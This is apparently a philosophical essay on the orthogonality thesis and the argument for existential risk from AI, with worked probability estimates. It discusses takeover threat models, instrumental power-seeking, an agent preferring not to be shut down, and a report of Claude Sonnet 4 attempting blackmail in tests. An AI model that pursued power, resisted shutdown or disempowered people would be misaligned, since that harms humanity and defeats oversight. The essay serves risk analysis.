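No computer could examine every possibility in chess, and the real world offers far more. The paper concludes that intelligent agents need many values, evolved or learned from people, to direct their attention.

Chess programs nevertheless play far better than people while pursuing a single goal. They have learned which moves deserve attention, and this learning serves that goal. A defender of the paper could reply that this works only in a narrow domain, but would need to show that whatever directs an agent's attention in the wider world must include concern for people. A paperclip agent might have its interest in paperclips built into every part of how it perceives and plans. Such an agent would lack the separation the paper criticizes and would still be an example of what Bostrom thinks possible.

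*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses the thesis more carefully. It treats orthogonality as one of two further premises needed to get from the claim that AIs will tend to seek power to the claim that this could be catastrophic. The claim about power has faced a similar charge. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. If so, defenders of the catastrophe argument can't use instrumental convergence to fill the gap between possible and likely unless they defend it further.

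### Removing one objection

Some defenders accept that the thesis is close to obvious and say it is supposed to be. In a note at the top of his draft, Armstrong wrote that his paper would succeed if it forced people to argue for the view that a smart AI will find the right morality, instead of assuming it. In the published version, he grants that someone who rejects moral realism might find the thesis too obvious to need defending.

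*Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* gives Yudkowsky as an example of someone who needed to hear the orthogonality thesis. He once argued that a superintelligence should be built as soon as possible because it could work out the meaning of life and achieve it. The post credits his later change of mind to his thinking about orthogonality and related topics. A reader objected that there were other ways to reject the early argument, and that the thesis might equally encourage someone to rush ahead, since it implies that an AI could have the goal of improving the world.

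The thesis is still not obvious to everyone. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that if some things are objectively worth pursuing, a superintelligent and truly rational agent would discover this and pursue them. After considering objections, its author gives the thesis a probability of about 50%. The argument relies on a richer idea of rationality than Bostrom's idea of intelligence, but it shows that some people take seriously the view Armstrong considered a mistake.

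A simple calculation shows how much removing the objection can achieve. Let g be the probability someone gives to the idea that great intelligence guarantees good goals, and let q be the probability of catastrophe if there is no such guarantee. Then:

**chance of catastrophe = (1 − g) × q**

If g is 90% and q is 20%, the chance of catastrophe is 2%. Someone who becomes convinced of the thesis reduces g to zero, which raises the chance to 20%. If q is only 0.1%, the same change of mind raises the chance from 0.01% to 0.1%. In both cases the person comes to think catastrophe is ten times as likely, but the thesis does not help determine q.

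This answers Belrose's question about why anyone would bother to state such a weak claim. It also means that defenders can't use the thesis against someone who already accepts that intelligence guarantees nothing and thinks q is small. Cooper reports several such conversations, in which people answered doubts about the level of risk by repeating Bostrom's image of two axes. If those reports are accurate, the charge of equivocation is fair against those people but not against Bostrom's paper.

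### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk, the risk of human extinction, as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. In the premise about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal without questioning it. They anticipate the reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. In that case, they say, orthogonality would apply only to the instrumental part, and the agent's other abilities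 might still affect its goals.

Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, including on ethical grounds, and sometimes change them. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to see this as a poor use of a life. Müller and Cannon see no reason why an agent far more intelligent than people couldn't do the same.

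Both premises could instead be about instrumental intelligence. Programs that play Go already surpass every human player, but they threaten nobody because their calculations cover only the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that more computers would help it win. That would mean considering things outside what Müller and Cannon call its frame, the set of things it treats as relevant.

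They compare the difference to the one between a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, and a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that an AI that can widen its frame like the general has general intelligence. They ask why such an AI would not also reflect on its own goals, and say that any line between widening its frame and reflecting on its goals "seems to be arbitrary".

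To illustrate this, they imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program. As they understand the standard picture, the program could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances. But it could not think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing a person because that would hurt.

Müller and Cannon consider two ways to rescue the argument. A relativist might say that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing for the AI to discover by reflecting. They reply that people who warn about AI neither state nor defend this assumption. Alternatively, the AI might see what is right but have no motive to do it. They doubt this is possible, and they think an argument that assumed it would no longer need orthogonality.

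They end by admitting that they may be wrong, and they accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage, perhaps even cause a catastrophe, if people design or use it badly. They deny only that this would result from general superintelligence.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström answers that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He considers in turn the four claims that Müller and Cannon had said a defender might make about superintelligent agents: that they can't reflect on their goals, that they can but wouldn't, that they would reflect but never revise their goals, or that they would revise them but not act on the new ones.

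He argues that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do whatever people can do intellectually. He also argues that if it revised its goals, it would act on the revised ones, because an AI's goals are whatever it acts to achieve. It would certainly choose to think about its instrumental goals, but how often it would question its final goal is unclear and may depend on its design.

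His main argument is about goal revision and resembles Yudkowsky's about Gandhi and the pill. A paperclip agent considering whether to switch to preserving ecosystems needs a standard for comparing the two goals. Its only standard is its present goal, so it will usually keep that goal.

The exceptions are threats and bargains like those Miller and colleagues describe. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the agent and every paperclip it can find unless the agent adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the agent complies, the AI offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The agent accepts because this leads to more paperclips. It has reflected on its final goal and changed it using only instrumental reasoning. Häggström says he can't think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he regards all intelligence as instrumental until someone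 finds a clear counterexample.

He then turns to the thoughts that AlphaGo+++ supposedly couldn't have. It could certainly consider the claim that killing everyone has negative utility, but it might not accept the claim, because greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false when killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged.

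Suppose the claim has a meaning that doesn't depend on the program's goal, for instance that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments or reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The program could recognise that the claim is true but might not be motivated by it. Häggström says three things would have to hold for the truth to change the program's behaviour: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and any such agent that discovers it must act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order.

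Häggström doubts that the Tall Order is true, but he concedes that most of his argument about revision would fail if it were. He answers Lindenfors by saying that an agent that abandoned paperclips never had them as its final goal. This answer assumes that such stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he is defending, and he admits that this is "a bit" circular.

Even the Tall Order might not protect people. Häggström cites Bostrom's point that if the true morality were to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence might convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon themselves say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse that view.

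### Whether one sense of intelligence is enough

Häggström is right that widening the frame doesn't require a different kind of intelligence. Müller and Cannon's own example supports him. Their general decides which battles matter and when to retreat, but she does it all to win the war. She can keep redefining the problem without asking whether her side should win. A Go program that takes its electricity supply into account is likewise considering a wider range of ways to win at Go.

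AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every computable environment, is an extreme example of the same point. Müller and Cannon agree that agents like AIXI have no room to revise their reward functions. AIXI therefore combines the widest possible frame with a goal it never questions. This shows that the combination is coherent, but not that a physical agent could have it, because AIXI can't exist.

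The line that seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon separates predicting what would happen from deciding what to pursue. Their list of inaccessible thoughts mixes the two. A superintelligent Go program would surely predict correctly that stabbing someone hurts, but its skill at prediction does not obviously force it to conclude that it should avoid stabbing people.

Müller and Cannon also say that the thesis denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. Bostrom's version doesn't deny this. It requires only that some highly intelligent agent could have a strange final goal, and that agent might reflect on the goal regularly and still keep it. So "intelligence" can mean broad skill at prediction and planning in both premises, as long as the Tall Order is false.

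Their point about human reflection still has some force as a point about likelihood. Häggström assumes an agent with a definite final goal in his argument about revision, and he attributes people's readiness to change their goals partly to confusion about what they want. An AI that shared this confusion, like one with the vague values that a reader of Armstrong's draft described, might change its goals as it reflects. That would make stable paperclip agents less common, but not impossible.

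Even once the meaning of "intelligence" is settled, it is unclear how strong the conclusion is. Häggström takes "risk" to mean any probability above zero. He argues that because we can't be certain of the Tall Order, it lowers the probability of catastrophe without eliminating it, so the conclusion stands. Almost anything is a risk by that standard, but he adds that he doesn't mean a tiny one. He puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at roughly 10%, but he refers readers to a book for his reasons, not to the two premises.

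## The weakest version the catastrophe argument needs

Müller and Cannon's two-premise summary of the catastrophe argument leaves out several steps. With those steps included, the argument has four premises:

1. People build an AI capable enough to kill or permanently disempower humanity.
2. The AI acquires a goal whose full pursuit would have that result.
3. Its intelligence does not lead it to give up or correct the goal.
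4. The AI is able to act on the goal, and nobody stops it in time.

A catastrophe follows if four claims are true: people will build a highly intelligent AI, its goals will be bad to begin with, its intelligence won't lead it to correct them, and nobody could switch it off. The orthogonality thesis mainly concerns the third claim and gives no reason to believe the other three.

A longer version of the argument, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, doesn't mention orthogonality. David Thorstad discusses it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. He also argues that aligned agents, whose goals suit people, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people and eventually disempower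 all of humanity, which he argues would be a catastrophe. The claim about difficulty implicitly assumes orthogonality, because if intelligence corrected bad goals by itself, an aligned superintelligence would be no harder to build than any other.

### From possible to likely enough to matter

Even if all four premises could be true together, it would follow only that a catastrophe is possible, and so that nobody can guarantee superintelligence will be safe. A conclusion about risk also needs a probability, because a possible event can be too unlikely to act on. For example, nobody changes a 12-digit code just because a stranger could guess it at the first attempt, since the chance of that is one in a trillion.

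Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, considers a superintelligence that is very likely, but not certain, to have good goals. That would be compatible with the orthogonality thesis, he notes, and yet it would undermine the argument for existential risk. The least that the argument needs is therefore a claim about likelihood:

**Among the AIs that people may actually build, high intelligence does not make catastrophic goals negligibly unlikely.**

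Whether a probability is negligible depends on what is at stake and on how many AIs people build. If each AI had a one in a million chance of having a catastrophic goal, the chance that at least one of ten separately designed AIs did would be about 0.001%. Among 100,000 such AIs, it would be nearly 10%. Copies of the same AI would share a goal, so they would count as one AI.

This minimal premise is much narrower than a claim about any goal, because one kind of catastrophic goal is enough to make it true. But it is stronger than a claim of logical possibility in one respect, because it concerns what is likely among AIs that people may really build. Neither the minimal premise nor the orthogonality thesis implies the other. If every possible superintelligence wanted only to control as much matter as it could, the premise would be true and the thesis false. The reverse would hold if every combination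 of intelligence and goals were possible, but intelligence in practice made all but one AI in a trillion benevolent.

AIs might also rarely acquire catastrophic goals for reasons unrelated to intelligence, such as careful training. The argument would then fail even though the minimal premise was true.

Dung finds some support for orthogonality in reinforcement learning. Developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, however pointless, and some game-playing AIs have learned to move in circles indefinitely because that earns points. He leaves open whether training on such varied rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. The experiments in which researchers made capable language models malicious also support the minimal premise, but it is similarly uncertain whether their results extend to much more capable systems.

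### An example with numbers

To estimate the chance of catastrophe from one AI project, we can give each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and then multiply:

**chance of catastrophe = P(built) × P(catastrophic goal) × P(not corrected) × P(not stopped)**

With invented probabilities of 80%, 20%, 90% and 30%, the result is:

**0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 0.043, or 4.3%**

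If we were certain that intelligence never corrects a catastrophic goal, the estimated probability of catastrophe would rise only to 4.8%. If the chance of acquiring such a goal were 2% rather than 20%, the estimate would fall to 0.43%. With these figures, the other premises matter far more than orthogonality.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose that an unknown law prevents superintelligences from wanting paperclips for their own sake but allows every other goal. The claim that high intelligence can be combined with any goal would then be false, though Bostrom's "more or less" might cover the exception. The catastrophe argument would be unaffected, because a superintelligence that wanted only staples would be just as dangerous.

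If superintelligences could have any goal except one that is friendly to people, orthogonality would be false, but the catastrophe argument would be stronger. Christiano (2015) thought orthogonality was more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips, and wrote that most plausible failures of orthogonality "are bad news, perhaps very bad news". If the chance of a catastrophic goal rose from 20% to 80%, the chance of catastrophe in the example would rise from 4.3% to about 17%. The chance of a catastrophic goal might still be below 100%, because an AI can be indifferent to people without endangering them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (*AI Survival Stories*, 2025) suggest that such an AI might care only about obscure mathematics, or leave Earth to explore space.

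If superintelligences could only have goals that some human has had, the argument would survive, but the risk might be smaller and would depend on whose goals the AI ended up with. Thorstad observes that very few people seek control over all humanity, partly because most find the idea unappealing. But some people have wanted conquest or revenge above almost everything else, and they had far less power than a superintelligence would.

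If only some goals are possible, the important question is whether those goals are safe. Häggström, drawing on a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures an AI's goal as a point that moves through a space of goals as the AI revises it, until it settles. According to the orthogonality thesis, it could settle almost anywhere. If every superintelligence had to adopt the one true morality, it could settle in only one place. If it could settle in only a limited number of places, designers would have to find out which were good for people and give the AI an initial goal that would move towards one of them.

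A reader of *orthogonality is expensive* describes a pessimistic view of restricted goals, in which goals compatible with human life form a thin thread through a space with a huge number of dimensions. On this view, if an AI's goal shifts slightly as the AI becomes more intelligent, the goal will almost always leave the thread, even if it can shift in only a few directions. The AI would be safe only if all of those directions ran along the thread. This assumes that even a small error in an AI's goal is fatal, which seems doubtful. Thorstad gives the example of an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which would be misaligned but hardly dangerous.

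If odd goals made an AI much less efficient, the argument would be weaker in some circumstances. Suppose that an AI with an odd goal needs ten times as much computing power as an equally able friendly one. If available computing power doubled every year, this would delay the odd AI by a little over three years, and without rivals it could then be just as dangerous. If it had to compete with friendly AIs that were ten times as productive, they would probably stop it, as Christiano's model of competing projects suggests. But the inefficiency helps only if it affects AIs with catastrophic goals. An AI that wanted only to expand its own influence might avoid it, and then friendly AIs could be the ones at a disadvantage.

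Intelligence and good goals might also be strongly but imperfectly correlated, in which case a few very capable exceptions could still matter a great deal. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree on values, though not a certainty, because it is an open question what these truths are and how people or AIs would discover them. Aaronson's observation that few great scientists supported the Nazis suggests a similar correlation in people. In a summary of his paper, Dung names Werner Heisenberg, a leading figure in Germany's wartime nuclear research, as perhaps the most striking exception.

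Such a correlation would defeat the argument only if exceptions were rare enough. If intelligence corrected catastrophic goals 90% of the time, instead of 10% as in the example, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 4.3% to 0.48%, which would still be alarming. If it corrected them 99.99% of the time, the chance would be about 1 in 200,000. The argument therefore needs only a connection loose enough to leave a meaningful number of exceptions, not the absolute separation of intelligence and values that *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* attributes to catastrophe scenarios.

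Finally, suppose that every superintelligence people could build would become benevolent. The argument would then fail for superintelligences, even if a superintelligent paperclip agent were still logically possible, but it might still work for less intelligent AIs. Dung notes that an AI could plausibly overpower humanity by surpassing people in a few strategically important areas, without being superintelligent. Cappelen and colleagues imagine millions of human-level AIs controlling much of the economy and many weapons. The argument would still apply to any AIs that were intelligent enough to be dangerous but not intelligent enough to become benevolent.

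A benevolent superintelligence would also have to care about people in particular, and one devoted to maximising pleasure might not. For that case, Häggström quotes a compromise from Bostrom's 2014 book, which is to devote almost the whole accessible universe to pleasure but keep a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, for humans and other animals.

Even if moral judgements necessarily motivate whoever makes them, this would not guarantee that a machine is benevolent. Dung interprets this view as a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Philosophers who hold it could accept that a machine might say killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, but they would say that the machine had not made a genuine moral judgement.

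### How an ordinary goal could be catastrophic

Few goals are about harming people, so the argument has to explain why pursuing other goals would harm them. Bostrom relies on instrumental convergence. He argues that a superintelligence that wanted only to calculate the decimals of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats, and that people might be threats and are certainly physical resources. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could go on acquiring resources after it had made them, in order to keep rechecking the count. Bostrom adds that it would do this only if it could get the extra resources without sacrificing anything else it cares about. An agent with even a weak wish to leave people alone would therefore have a reason to stop.

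In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney tests the claim that most agents would seek power. He considers an agent whose goals are unknown, so that it is as likely to value one outcome as any other. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for them, that it can bring about. He proves that this agent is more likely to choose one option over another if the first allows everything the second does and more. The agent is almost certain to choose the first option if it widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might roughly do.

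Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which option gives more power. A version of Tarsney's example has four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one will choose A, which guarantees a good result, over B, which gives a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that wants just one of the outcomes will choose B, which gives it a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. So we need to know something about the agent's goals to predict its choice.

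Tarsney thinks power-seeking is easier to predict when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it wants. If AIs live among many powerful rivals, as people do now, his results may be of little use for predicting what they will do. He also points out that power need not come at anyone else's expense. If several friends are all happy to let the others choose the pizza toppings, each has complete power over the order.

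Tarsney says that getting from power-seeking to catastrophe also requires showing that developers can't be very confident of having removed the tendency before they first use an AI, and that a superhuman AI that valued power would be a catastrophic danger. Orthogonality supports the point about confidence, but only together with the claim that alignment is difficult. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AIs will be anything like random, and he isn't sure how much weight to give the catastrophe argument as a whole.

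Thorstad argues that the catastrophe argument needs the strongest of three claims about instrumental convergence:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

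Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Likewise, an AI would be willing to disempower humanity to gain power only if it cared very little about people or cared enormously about something else.

Thorstad also criticises theorems about what most possible goals would lead an agent to do. In a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, most ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among outcomes make it better for the agent to stay on than to shut down. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on its own values, and that it may never have been likely to have the shuffled ones. He mildly values helping an old lady across the road and strongly disvalues robbing her. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but given how people learn values, he could not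 easily have ended up that way. His objection also limits what Tarsney's results can establish about real AIs, as Tarsney would probably accept, because the probability of a catastrophic goal has to be estimated from evidence about how training produces goals.

Thorstad's own evidence about training is less convincing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer as fast as possible. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows a language model can identify what is wrong with the plan, but it is weak evidence about what a model would do. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes misbehaved in Kutasov and colleagues' tests, although it could presumably have explained what was wrong with blackmail.

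The argument also needs less than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is a claim about what a wide range of agents would be likely to do. A single sufficiently powerful AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% can accept most of Thorstad's criticisms, but those criticisms are a much bigger problem for someone who thinks building superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

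### Ways for humanity to survive

Cappelen and colleagues divide up the probability differently, by asking how humanity might survive the next few thousand years. Scientific obstacles might prevent AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity, or people might ban the research that would make it that powerful. If AI did become that powerful, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity. Failing that, people might reliably detect and disable any AI that tried. Humanity would be destroyed only if all four of these safeguards failed.

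If each of four safeguards has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is 1 in 10,000. Raising the estimate for each safeguard from 10% to 90% therefore lowers the estimated chance of destruction by a factor of 6,561.

A lack of information doesn't justify the 6.25% figure, because the result depends on how many safeguards are counted. Ten safeguards instead of four, each with a 50% chance, would give about 0.1%. The estimate therefore depends on the evidence about each safeguard, and Cappelen and colleagues describe serious problems with all four. They conclude that the chance of destruction is at least 5%. Someone who gives obstacles and bans together an 80% chance of success would need to be at least 75% confident in safe goals or oversight to get below 5%.

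Some obstacles to safe goals don't depend on strange goals. Companies will want AI workers that promote their interests against other companies' interests, which would put those AIs in conflict with some people from the start. An AI that left Earth wouldn't solve the problem, because developers would go back to work on one they could use.

Oversight would have to last for a very long time. If it had a 0.1% chance of failing catastrophically each year, the chance of at least one failure in 2,000 years would be about 86%. The total risk could stay small if the annual risk fell quickly enough, but Cappelen and colleagues expect AI's abilities to sometimes outpace safety methods.

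Orthogonality is relevant mainly to the hope that AIs will have safe goals. Someone could accept every version of the thesis and still expect a ban or good oversight to save humanity.

### The hope of building safe AI

Anyone who hopes to build a safe superintelligence also needs a version of the thesis, because they can succeed only if high intelligence is compatible with goals that are good for people, or at least harmless to them. Arbital describes implementation dependence, the claim that people could build both aligned and unaligned AIs, as the core of the argument that solving the alignment problem is necessary and possible.

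The argument for danger requires that catastrophic goals not be too rare among the AIs people may actually build. Hope for a good outcome depends on at least one method of producing good goals that people can find, use and check. Such a method could exist even if good goals would hardly ever arise by accident. Similarly, engineers routinely build safe bridges, though very few of the possible arrangements of a thousand tonnes of steel would make one.

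A safe AI might also have to compete with others. A small loss of efficiency would probably do little harm, but a friendly AI that was far weaker than its rivals couldn't protect anyone from them. If highly intelligent AIs could not have friendly goals at all, people would have to avoid building them, control them for as long as they existed, or hope they were harmlessly indifferent.
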